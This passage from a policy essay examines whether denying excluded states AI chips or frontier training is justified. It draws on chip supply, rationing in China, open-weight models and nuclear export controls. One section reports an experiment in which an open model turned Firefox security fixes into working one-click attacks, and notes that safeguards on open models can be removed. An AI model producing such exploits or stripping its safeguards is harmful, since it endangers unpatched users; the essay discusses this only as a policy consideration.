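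If Huawei met its 2026 production plan, that year's chips would match about 470,000 H100s in peak speed. Light use by all 1.4 billion people in China would take about 98,000 H100s with a model that has 30 billion active parameters, or 340,000 with Kimi K3. Heavy use by agents would take many times Huawei's planned output, so Chinese buyers could easily absorb every chip it makes. Huawei did offer small numbers of older chips to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia in 2025. That May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules. A Malaysian company with American customers would take that warning seriously, but a state already under embargo has less to lose by ignoring it.

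Some excluded states have bought restricted chips through third countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. If each held eight H100s, the servers could run a 30-billion-parameter model for about 127 million light users, which is close to Russia's population. The same chips could also complete a training run slightly larger than GPT-4's in 90 days. A smaller, poorer state such as Cuba could not easily spend $300 million on servers.

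### Use in Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Ground News' *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* gives 23% to 25% for Iran and Syria. Microsoft bases its adoption figures on adjusted records from its own products.

These shares are weaker evidence for open weights than they look, because they appear to count people who use DeepSeek's free chatbot, which mostly runs on the company's own servers. A user in Minsk relies on a foreign service, as an API customer does, and would lose it if DeepSeek blocked Belarus. DeepSeek's share was often highest where Huawei and other Chinese companies sold phones with it as the default chatbot, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft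 report says* (2026). Few people in Belarus and Cuba used AI at all, according to the same article, so a large share there may mean few users.

AI use is growing even in countries cut off from American services. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that the proportion of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 34% in Japan. Much of the growth in the first three countries probably comes from Chinese services.

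Companies that build on downloaded models are better evidence for this route. T-Bank, a large Russian bank under American sanctions, trained Alibaba's Qwen further to make its Russian-language models T-lite and T-pro. Yandex trained its small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch but started the larger Pro version from Qwen's weights. In Iran, the research centre Part AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 to Persian in 2024. None of these organisations needed Alibaba or Meta to keep serving them. Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek's share would not capture this use, since a bank that runs Qwen on its own machines sends no traffic to DeepSeek.

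### Rationing in China

China has more chips than any other country the United States restricts, and some of the best open models, yet its companies still struggle to meet everyday demand for AI. Fortune (June 2024), citing The Information, reported that Chinese companies were rationing AI services because they lacked chips. Kuaishou, a video platform, had to limit how many people could test its video generator.

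By April 2026 rationing had spread to most of the large providers, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). An AI-generated digest of the article gives details:

- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level in January, then raised prices.
- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant during the Spring Festival to save chips.
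- DeepSeek's service failed for nearly 12 hours in late March.
- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April, and the premium one often sold out.

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July, three days after it launched Kimi K3 (Caixin, *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups*, 2026). Chip problems have also delayed a launch. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

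Export controls are only part of the explanation. American companies can buy any Nvidia chip, but they also limit use, and an expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says they currently prefer this to raising prices. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought Moonshot paused new subscriptions mainly because it had not foreseen K3's popularity, according to WPXI's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026).

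Suppose, as a rough calculation, that lifting the controls would double China's computing power overnight. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI estimates for the world, demand would catch up with the extra chips in about eight months. Controls therefore probably make rationing start earlier and become more severe, but lifting them would not end it. They also slow recovery. An American provider that misjudges demand can order more of the best chips and wait for delivery, while a Chinese one has to find a licensed shipment, a foreign data centre or Huawei chips. Chinese officials also caused some of the shortage by discouraging companies from buying the H20.

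Much of the rationing affected coding tools. Zhipu's chief executive estimated that coding agents use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Simple uses such as discharge summaries should be easier to protect. But a hospital that shares a provider with software companies can still lose its service in an outage, and an excluded state with far fewer chips than China would have to ration sooner.

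Open weights reduce the effect of a provider's chip shortage on customers who can switch to another provider. Moonshot published K3's weights eight days after it closed subscriptions, and by November Artificial Analysis listed 18 companies offering K3.1 Pro. A customer in Brazil could switch to one of them, but a customer in Shanghai would mostly find other Chinese providers that were also short of chips.

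### If frontier training or publication stops

A state that only downloads models depends on developers who train large ones, so a training limit would cut off its supply if it were set below the amount of computing those developers use. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading open model in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24. A worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped both, while a ban above 10^25 would have allowed them.

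A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would probably have prohibited Kimi K3. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 reaches that limit after 16 trillion training tokens. K2.5's training compute implies that it used about 30 trillion tokens, and the same number would put K3 at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Only a threshold around 10^26 FLOP would allow both today's best open model and a somewhat larger successor.

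Open models also benefit from frontier training that other developers paid for. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took an estimated 86 times as much compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the methods used by Moonshot, Kimi's developer, must account for part of the saving. But later developers can also learn from published research and, through distillation, from closed models' answers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. If every country stopped frontier training, open models might catch up with the last closed ones and then improve much more slowly.

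China is the main target of American chip controls, and its companies also publish most of the best models that other excluded states can download. If suppliers kept Chinese companies from training frontier models, Iranian and Cuban users would lose their best source of models. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, losing every Chinese model would have left those users 177 days behind the frontier instead of 93, with Amazon's Ergo as the best remaining choice. That loss is modest as long as American companies keep publishing models.

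Companies may not keep releasing open-weight models. Meta's Llama was the base for KazLLM, SEA-LION v3 and Latam-GPT, but Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Companies publish weights partly to win customers from better-known rivals, and a company that has won them has less reason to continue. Washington or Beijing might also tell companies to stop if it came to see open models as a danger.

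The state would keep every model it had already downloaded. A hospital could use one to write summaries for years, with retrieval to supply new drug guidelines. The loss would be greater in programming, where an old model may not know current software, and in computer security, where attackers may have a newer model.

A shortage of chips also widens the gap in practice. Moonshot tested K3 at its maximum reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis compares models over time at their highest-scoring settings. A state that had to use a lower setting to serve everyone would get worse answers from the same weights, so the 93-day lag applies only to users with enough chips to match the tests. Ord similarly argues that inference scaling makes published weights less useful to anyone who can't afford to run them at length.

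### The danger in open weights

Someone worried about dangerous AI could object that open weights give an excluded state too much capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 wrote attacks on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, so anyone who can work out what the fix repairs can briefly exploit the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

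At 8 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 fits on ten H100s, few enough to escape inspection under the MIRI draft. The provider of a closed model can refuse a request for an attack or suspend the account, but users of an open model can remove its safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in computer attacks. Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months.

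For this kind of ability, then, denying a state frontier training delays the state by roughly half a year, after which it can download a comparable open model. This is a problem for the argument's defenders, because the more reliably open models protect ordinary use, the less the restriction withholds. A supplier club could make the restriction more effective by stopping its own developers from publishing models, but that would also deny those models to hospitals.

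Defenders of the restriction can reply that a half-year delay is still useful. Software companies can use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open model of similar ability, and the Firefox attacks depended on users not yet having the update. The delay is less useful against biological weapons, since vaccinating a population takes longer than updating a browser. They can also argue that a state with few chips could run only a few attacks at once, although the Firefox results suggest that a few may be enough.

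A club could instead test each finished model and allow publication only if it added little to what attackers could already do. Most civil work doesn't need the newest model, and one gaming card can already run a model good enough for many routine tasks. But computer security and programming draw on the same skills. A model that can turn a software fix into an attack can also help a small hospital's engineers find holes in their own systems, and those engineers would be the last to get that help under such a rule.

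## Whether a narrower denial is easier to justify

The argument's fifth premise is that a denial is easier to justify if it spares ordinary economic uses. To test this premise separately from the others, suppose that suppliers could deny a state frontier AI training without reducing the AI available to its hospitals, schools and shops.

Restricting only frontier training would answer the most serious charge against the denial, that it hurts people who have nothing to do with the danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* defines sanctions as the "politically motivated withdrawal of customary trade or financial relations", which fits a chip ban on a regular customer. Philosophers often judge sanctions by two principles from the ethics of war. The harm should fall on those responsible for the threat (discrimination), and it should not be excessive for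 the good it does (proportionality). Sparing hospitals and schools makes the denial easier to justify under both principles, but it doesn't show that the denial prevents any danger, or that the suppliers have the right to decide who may train frontier models.

### Doing no more harm than the aim requires

Proportionality is usually also taken to require that a restriction do no more harm than its aim makes necessary. American law has a version of this condition in the US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), which permits export controls "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy, after full consideration of their effect on the American economy. The clause doesn't mention the economy of the country refused the goods.

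The condition rules out a broad restriction only if a narrower one would work about as well. Suppose that refusing a state all AI chips prevents 100 units of harm and causes 40, for a net gain of 60. A training-only denial that prevents 80 and causes 4 is clearly better, with a net gain of 76. If it prevents only 50 and causes 4, the net gain is 46, and a supplier could reasonably argue for the broad refusal. These totals also leave out that the state's own people bear most of the harm a denial causes, while much of the benefit goes to others.

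Refusing all advanced chips is hard to defend if the only aim is to prevent a training run of 10^27 FLOP. For the state of 50 million people, a cap of 20,000 H100s would make that run take years while still covering light everyday use. Refusing those 20,000 chips too would do a lot of harm and add very little protection. But if the supplier also wants to prevent dangerous inference, even the first thousand chips matter, because about 820 H100s might have been enough for the Navier–Stokes search. A supplier that defends its policy as a way to stop frontier training can't then use the wider aim to decide how many chips to refuse.

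Refusing only large clusters does less harm, but how much less depends on the threshold. A supplier would have to cap the state's whole fleet at about 3,900 H100s to make a training run of 10^26 FLOP take at least two years. That is slightly more than light use needs on average, but less than half of what it needs at the busiest hour.

Exporters could supply a country with many more chips if it accepted inspections. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that accept international safeguards on AI development. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), many buyers in countries that face US export restrictions because of fears about resale would welcome a way to prove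 that they are complying with their licences.

If inspection works, denying chips to a state that accepts inspection does more harm than the aim requires. But Ansari finds that the hardware checks most needed to verify a treaty are also the least developed, though he would accept hardware that reveals tampering rather than require hardware that prevents it. A state that refuses inspection is partly responsible for what it loses, but less so if the terms would let a rival switch off the chips in the state's hospitals.

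Belfield calls his proposal "a high fence but a very small yard" because the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips. But he also says these chips are necessary for large-scale inference, so ordinary use would suffer without them.

### Reactors without enrichment plants

For half a century, nuclear suppliers have sold reactors and fuel while restricting the technology for making fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons designers usually want about 90%. Enrichment raises the proportion, and the same kind of machine can enrich uranium for fuel or for weapons. Suppliers also restrict reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

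The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 doesn't forbid civil enrichment. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy within the treaty's limits. It also gives parties a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has to reconcile its controls with that right.

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), a state without nuclear weapons can normally buy reactors and fuel only if it accepts international safeguards on all its nuclear material. Members should then help it obtain fuel on the world market. The conditions for enrichment and reprocessing technology are stricter and were mostly added in a 2011 revision. The buyer must comply fully with the NPT, have no serious safeguards breach under consideration, apply its own export controls, and promise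 never to use the technology for explosives. For enrichment, suppliers should also seek a binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20%, and should deliver the equipment in a form the buyer can't copy.

These special arrangements for enrichment may not take away the rights of a state that meets the criteria. Hibbs (2011), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the revision a "patchwork compromise". Some states feared discrimination by the few countries that do nearly all the world's commercial fuel processing.

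The guidelines thus give buyers published conditions they can try to meet. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes cooperation as the principle and restrictions as the exception, and reports that members have refused listed items to few NPT parties. The group's account of itself is hardly neutral, but outsiders can at least check a refusal against the written criteria. A club that only named the states barred from frontier training would give those states no conditions to meet.

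The Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier club for conventional arms and related goods, goes further in principle. Its founding text promises that it will not be directed against any state and "will not impede bona fide civil transactions" (Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996). An AI supplier club that adopted both promises could not publish a list of excluded states, and would have to decide when a sale of chips is genuinely civil. A Chinese online shop's order for 10,000 chips may be genuine, but the same chips could later train a frontier model. The second promise therefore describes well what a narrow control should achieve, but gives an export official little help in deciding whether to approve that order.

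### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A state that buys all its reactor fuel abroad has reason to worry that its suppliers will stop selling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore owns a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for a large reactor to power a big city for three years. A member state can buy from the reserve if it can't get fuel elsewhere and is complying with a full safeguards agreement.

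Plans similar to this seemingly generous offer met strong opposition. In November 2009 the IAEA's board voted on a Russian fuel reserve of 120 tonnes. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that 23 countries supported it and eight opposed it. Four of the opponents, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia and Venezuela, had no enrichment plant and no working power reactor, so the plan would not have taken away anything they were using.

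Some states objected to the fuel bank because they feared it would erode their rights under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some early proposals had required recipients to give up enrichment, and suspicion remained after the sponsors dropped that condition. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that some states also disliked the agency calling enrichment "sensitive", because they saw the label as a way to discourage a peaceful technology that might help them develop.

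In December 2010, the board voted 28 to none, with six abstentions, to approve the reserve that went to Kazakhstan. By then the agency had stated that states' rights to build their own plants "shall remain intact". Horner's list of votes shows that none of the eight earlier opponents voted in favour. Four abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board. The new wording may have softened the opposition, but it didn't win those countries' support.

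This is a difficulty for the fifth premise, because sparing what a state uses today doesn't answer a complaint about what it may one day want to build. The regional news site Trend pointed out that the guarantee was also incomplete, because a reactor needs fuel rods and the few countries that make them had not promised to supply them. Similarly, if a club guaranteed the weights of a good model to excluded states but refused them the chips to run it, the guarantee would not help them much.

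### Chips are more like centrifuges than fuel

The nuclear comparison holds in several respects. Both technologies have valuable civil uses, both can become dangerous with further processing, and a few suppliers control the essential equipment. Belfield finds AI supply even more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

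The comparison with nuclear fuel fails at the point that matters most for a training-only restriction, because a reactor can't enrich its own fuel. Enriching uranium from 5% to 90% uranium-235 takes less work than the percentages suggest, since most of the effort goes into the early stages. Making a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 193 separative work units, the unit engineers use to measure enrichment effort. About 150 of them, or 78%, go into reaching 5%. But a state with only a reactor has no machine to do the other 22%, and building an enrichment plant takes years.

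A cluster that runs models can start training the same day. A state with 350,000 H100s serving agents could load different software and finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in about three months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves little time to stop a country that breaks their treaty. They estimate that if governments instead dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

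Belfield compares AI training to uranium enrichment and chips to uranium. Chips might be better compared to the centrifuges that enrich it, and a model's answers to the electricity that reactors generate. On that comparison, nuclear practice supports selling excluded states access to models and being very careful about selling them chips. It gives much less support for selling chips freely and forbidding only one use of them.

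### Dependence as a harm

A state that can use foreign models but can't train its own depends on the countries that can. That dependence can do harm even if no supplier ever interrupts the service. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a person dominated if someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will, however kindly that power is used. An excluded state might likewise soften its trade or foreign policy to protect its hospitals' access to AI.

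*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) offers satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Even close allies in Europe built their own system, Galileo, rather than rely on American assurances. China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

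The export controls of June 2026 showed the risk for AI. The US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

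A defender can reply that a ban takes little from most states, because they could never have afforded frontier training and would depend on foreign models anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves consider such training out of reach for all but a handful of countries, because the cost of the largest runs grows two- to threefold or more each year. This reply is good for Cuba but poor for China, which has the money, the engineers and its own leading developers.

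The design of the denial also matters, because it affects how dependent a state is on its supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states control the machines that run their models and keep open-weight models as insurance. A supplier that sells a state enough chips for its ordinary uses leaves it much less dependent than one that offers only an API, even if access is guaranteed.

### Income lost later

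Cheaper models eventually match today's frontier models and take over routine office work. A state barred from training frontier models may therefore lose little at first but a great deal as this happens.

How much the state loses depends on whether it stays a fixed time behind or keeps falling further behind. Suppose the state of 50 million people has an income of $1 trillion a year, and that improvements in AI add one percentage point to growth wherever people can use them. If the state gets each improvement a year late, its income is always about 1% lower than it would have been. At today's income, it loses $10 billion a year, or $200 per person. A six-month delay, roughly the lag of open-weight models, would halve the loss.

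Suppose the denial instead slows the state's growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, perhaps because its best engineers emigrate and its companies never learn to build advanced systems. The loss is smaller at first, but it reaches 1% after five years and about 4% after twenty, or $800 per person at today's income. These figures are invented, but they show how a denial that looks harmless in its first year may do damage over a generation.

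As long as others keep publishing or selling good models, the fixed delay is the more likely result for ordinary users, since a clinic can use a model no matter who trained it. The state would still lose the profits and skills that come with a frontier industry. Suppliers can't dismiss that loss because ordinary use continues, although they can argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies it. The loss also grows with the length of the ban, and Scher and colleagues expect that the ban they propose might have to last for decades.

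### Suppliers who exempt themselves

Belfield accepts that critics could accuse his chip agreement of creating an "unfair divide", as the NPT does, between states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group reply that they face the same conditions as everyone else when they import nuclear goods, and most of them do import. The group also acknowledges that outsiders had no part in writing its guidelines. In 2008 it exempted India from the requirement to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards, even though India has never joined the NPT and India's 1974 nuclear test prompted the group's creation.

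Unfairness alone doesn't make a denial wrong. If a sixth frontier developer would add to the danger, it would do so even though the suppliers host the other five. But a supplier that says frontier training is too dangerous to permit has to explain why its own companies continue. The NPT at least obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Non-nuclear states have good reason to complain that they kept their side of that bargain better than the nuclear powers did, but a one-sided ban on frontier training would offer excluded states no commitment in return.

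### Controls that widen

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1978 with a list of items specially designed for nuclear use. In 1992 it added goods that also have other industrial uses, after an NPT member used such goods in a secret weapons programme. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" for unlisted items that might contribute to a weapons programme. American AI controls widened faster. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, they began with chips in 2022, expanded in January 2025 to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and expanded again in June 2026 to cover access to running models.

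Governments can also relax or drop controls. The United States dropped most of its restrictions on exporting encryption by 2000, and it abandoned the rule on weights before the rule's main obligations took effect. In both cases American companies had complained about lost sales. Companies in supplier countries may put up less resistance to a control that costs them little, as a ban on frontier training in a few excluded states might.

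Widening a control can be justified, as when the 1992 nuclear controls closed a gap that a government had exploited. But a supplier that asks for support because its control is narrow owes the excluded state some protection against a wider one. It could, for example, set an expiry date and require new evidence for each extension. Without such protection, the control's likely future scope is a better basis for judging it than its initial scope.

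### The same threshold for everyone or only for some

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP in all countries, including the United States and China, and they call their measures "proportionate to the risks". A supplier club could adopt the same threshold but apply it only to excluded states. A laboratory in one of those states would face the same limit under either ban, but the club's ban would be much harder to justify.

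One reason is that a selective ban would prevent less than a ban on all developers. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and one of them is in an excluded state. The annual chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. Stopping only the excluded developer lowers it to 7.8%, while stopping all five removes it. If the excluded developer were far more reckless than the others, with a 10% chance, stopping it alone would lower the combined chance from 17% to 7.8%. The case for a selective ban therefore depends on evidence about the excluded state, which a FLOP threshold can't supply.

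Suppliers also have less reason to choose a selective threshold carefully than a universal one. If they set a universal threshold too low, their own companies and researchers lose work and they will hear about the mistake quickly, whereas the harm from a selective threshold set too low falls mostly on people who can't vote them out. An excluded state could therefore reasonably ask for an independent review of a selective threshold, which it would not need if the threshold were universal.

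The universal ban may, however, be harder on ordinary users than a selective one. Under a worldwide limit of 10^24 FLOP, hospitals everywhere would be limited to existing models and whatever developers could build below the limit. Under a selective ban at the same level, developers elsewhere would keep training above it, and a hospital in an excluded state might download or rent better models each year. Its country would fall behind its competitors but could become richer than it would under the universal ban.

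Which ban is easier to justify depends on its purpose. If the danger is that any developer might build an AI nobody can control, a selective ban leaves most of that danger, and only a universal ban does enough good to justify the harm it causes. If the danger is that a particular government will use AI to attack its neighbours, a selective ban is the natural response, because a universal one would also restrict many states that pose no such threat. If suppliers mainly want to stay ahead of a rival, a selective ban helps them do so, but the rival's citizens have no reason to accept it, even if it barely affects their hospitals.

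Equal thresholds also don't give states equal power, since the United States and China would lead the MIRI treaty's council. Belfield's agreement would in principle be open to any state that met its safeguards, but he thinks the agency overseeing those safeguards is more likely to consist of American allies, without China. For China, that would be close to a selective ban with an entry procedure. The procedure would make the ban easier to defend only if China had a real chance of admission.
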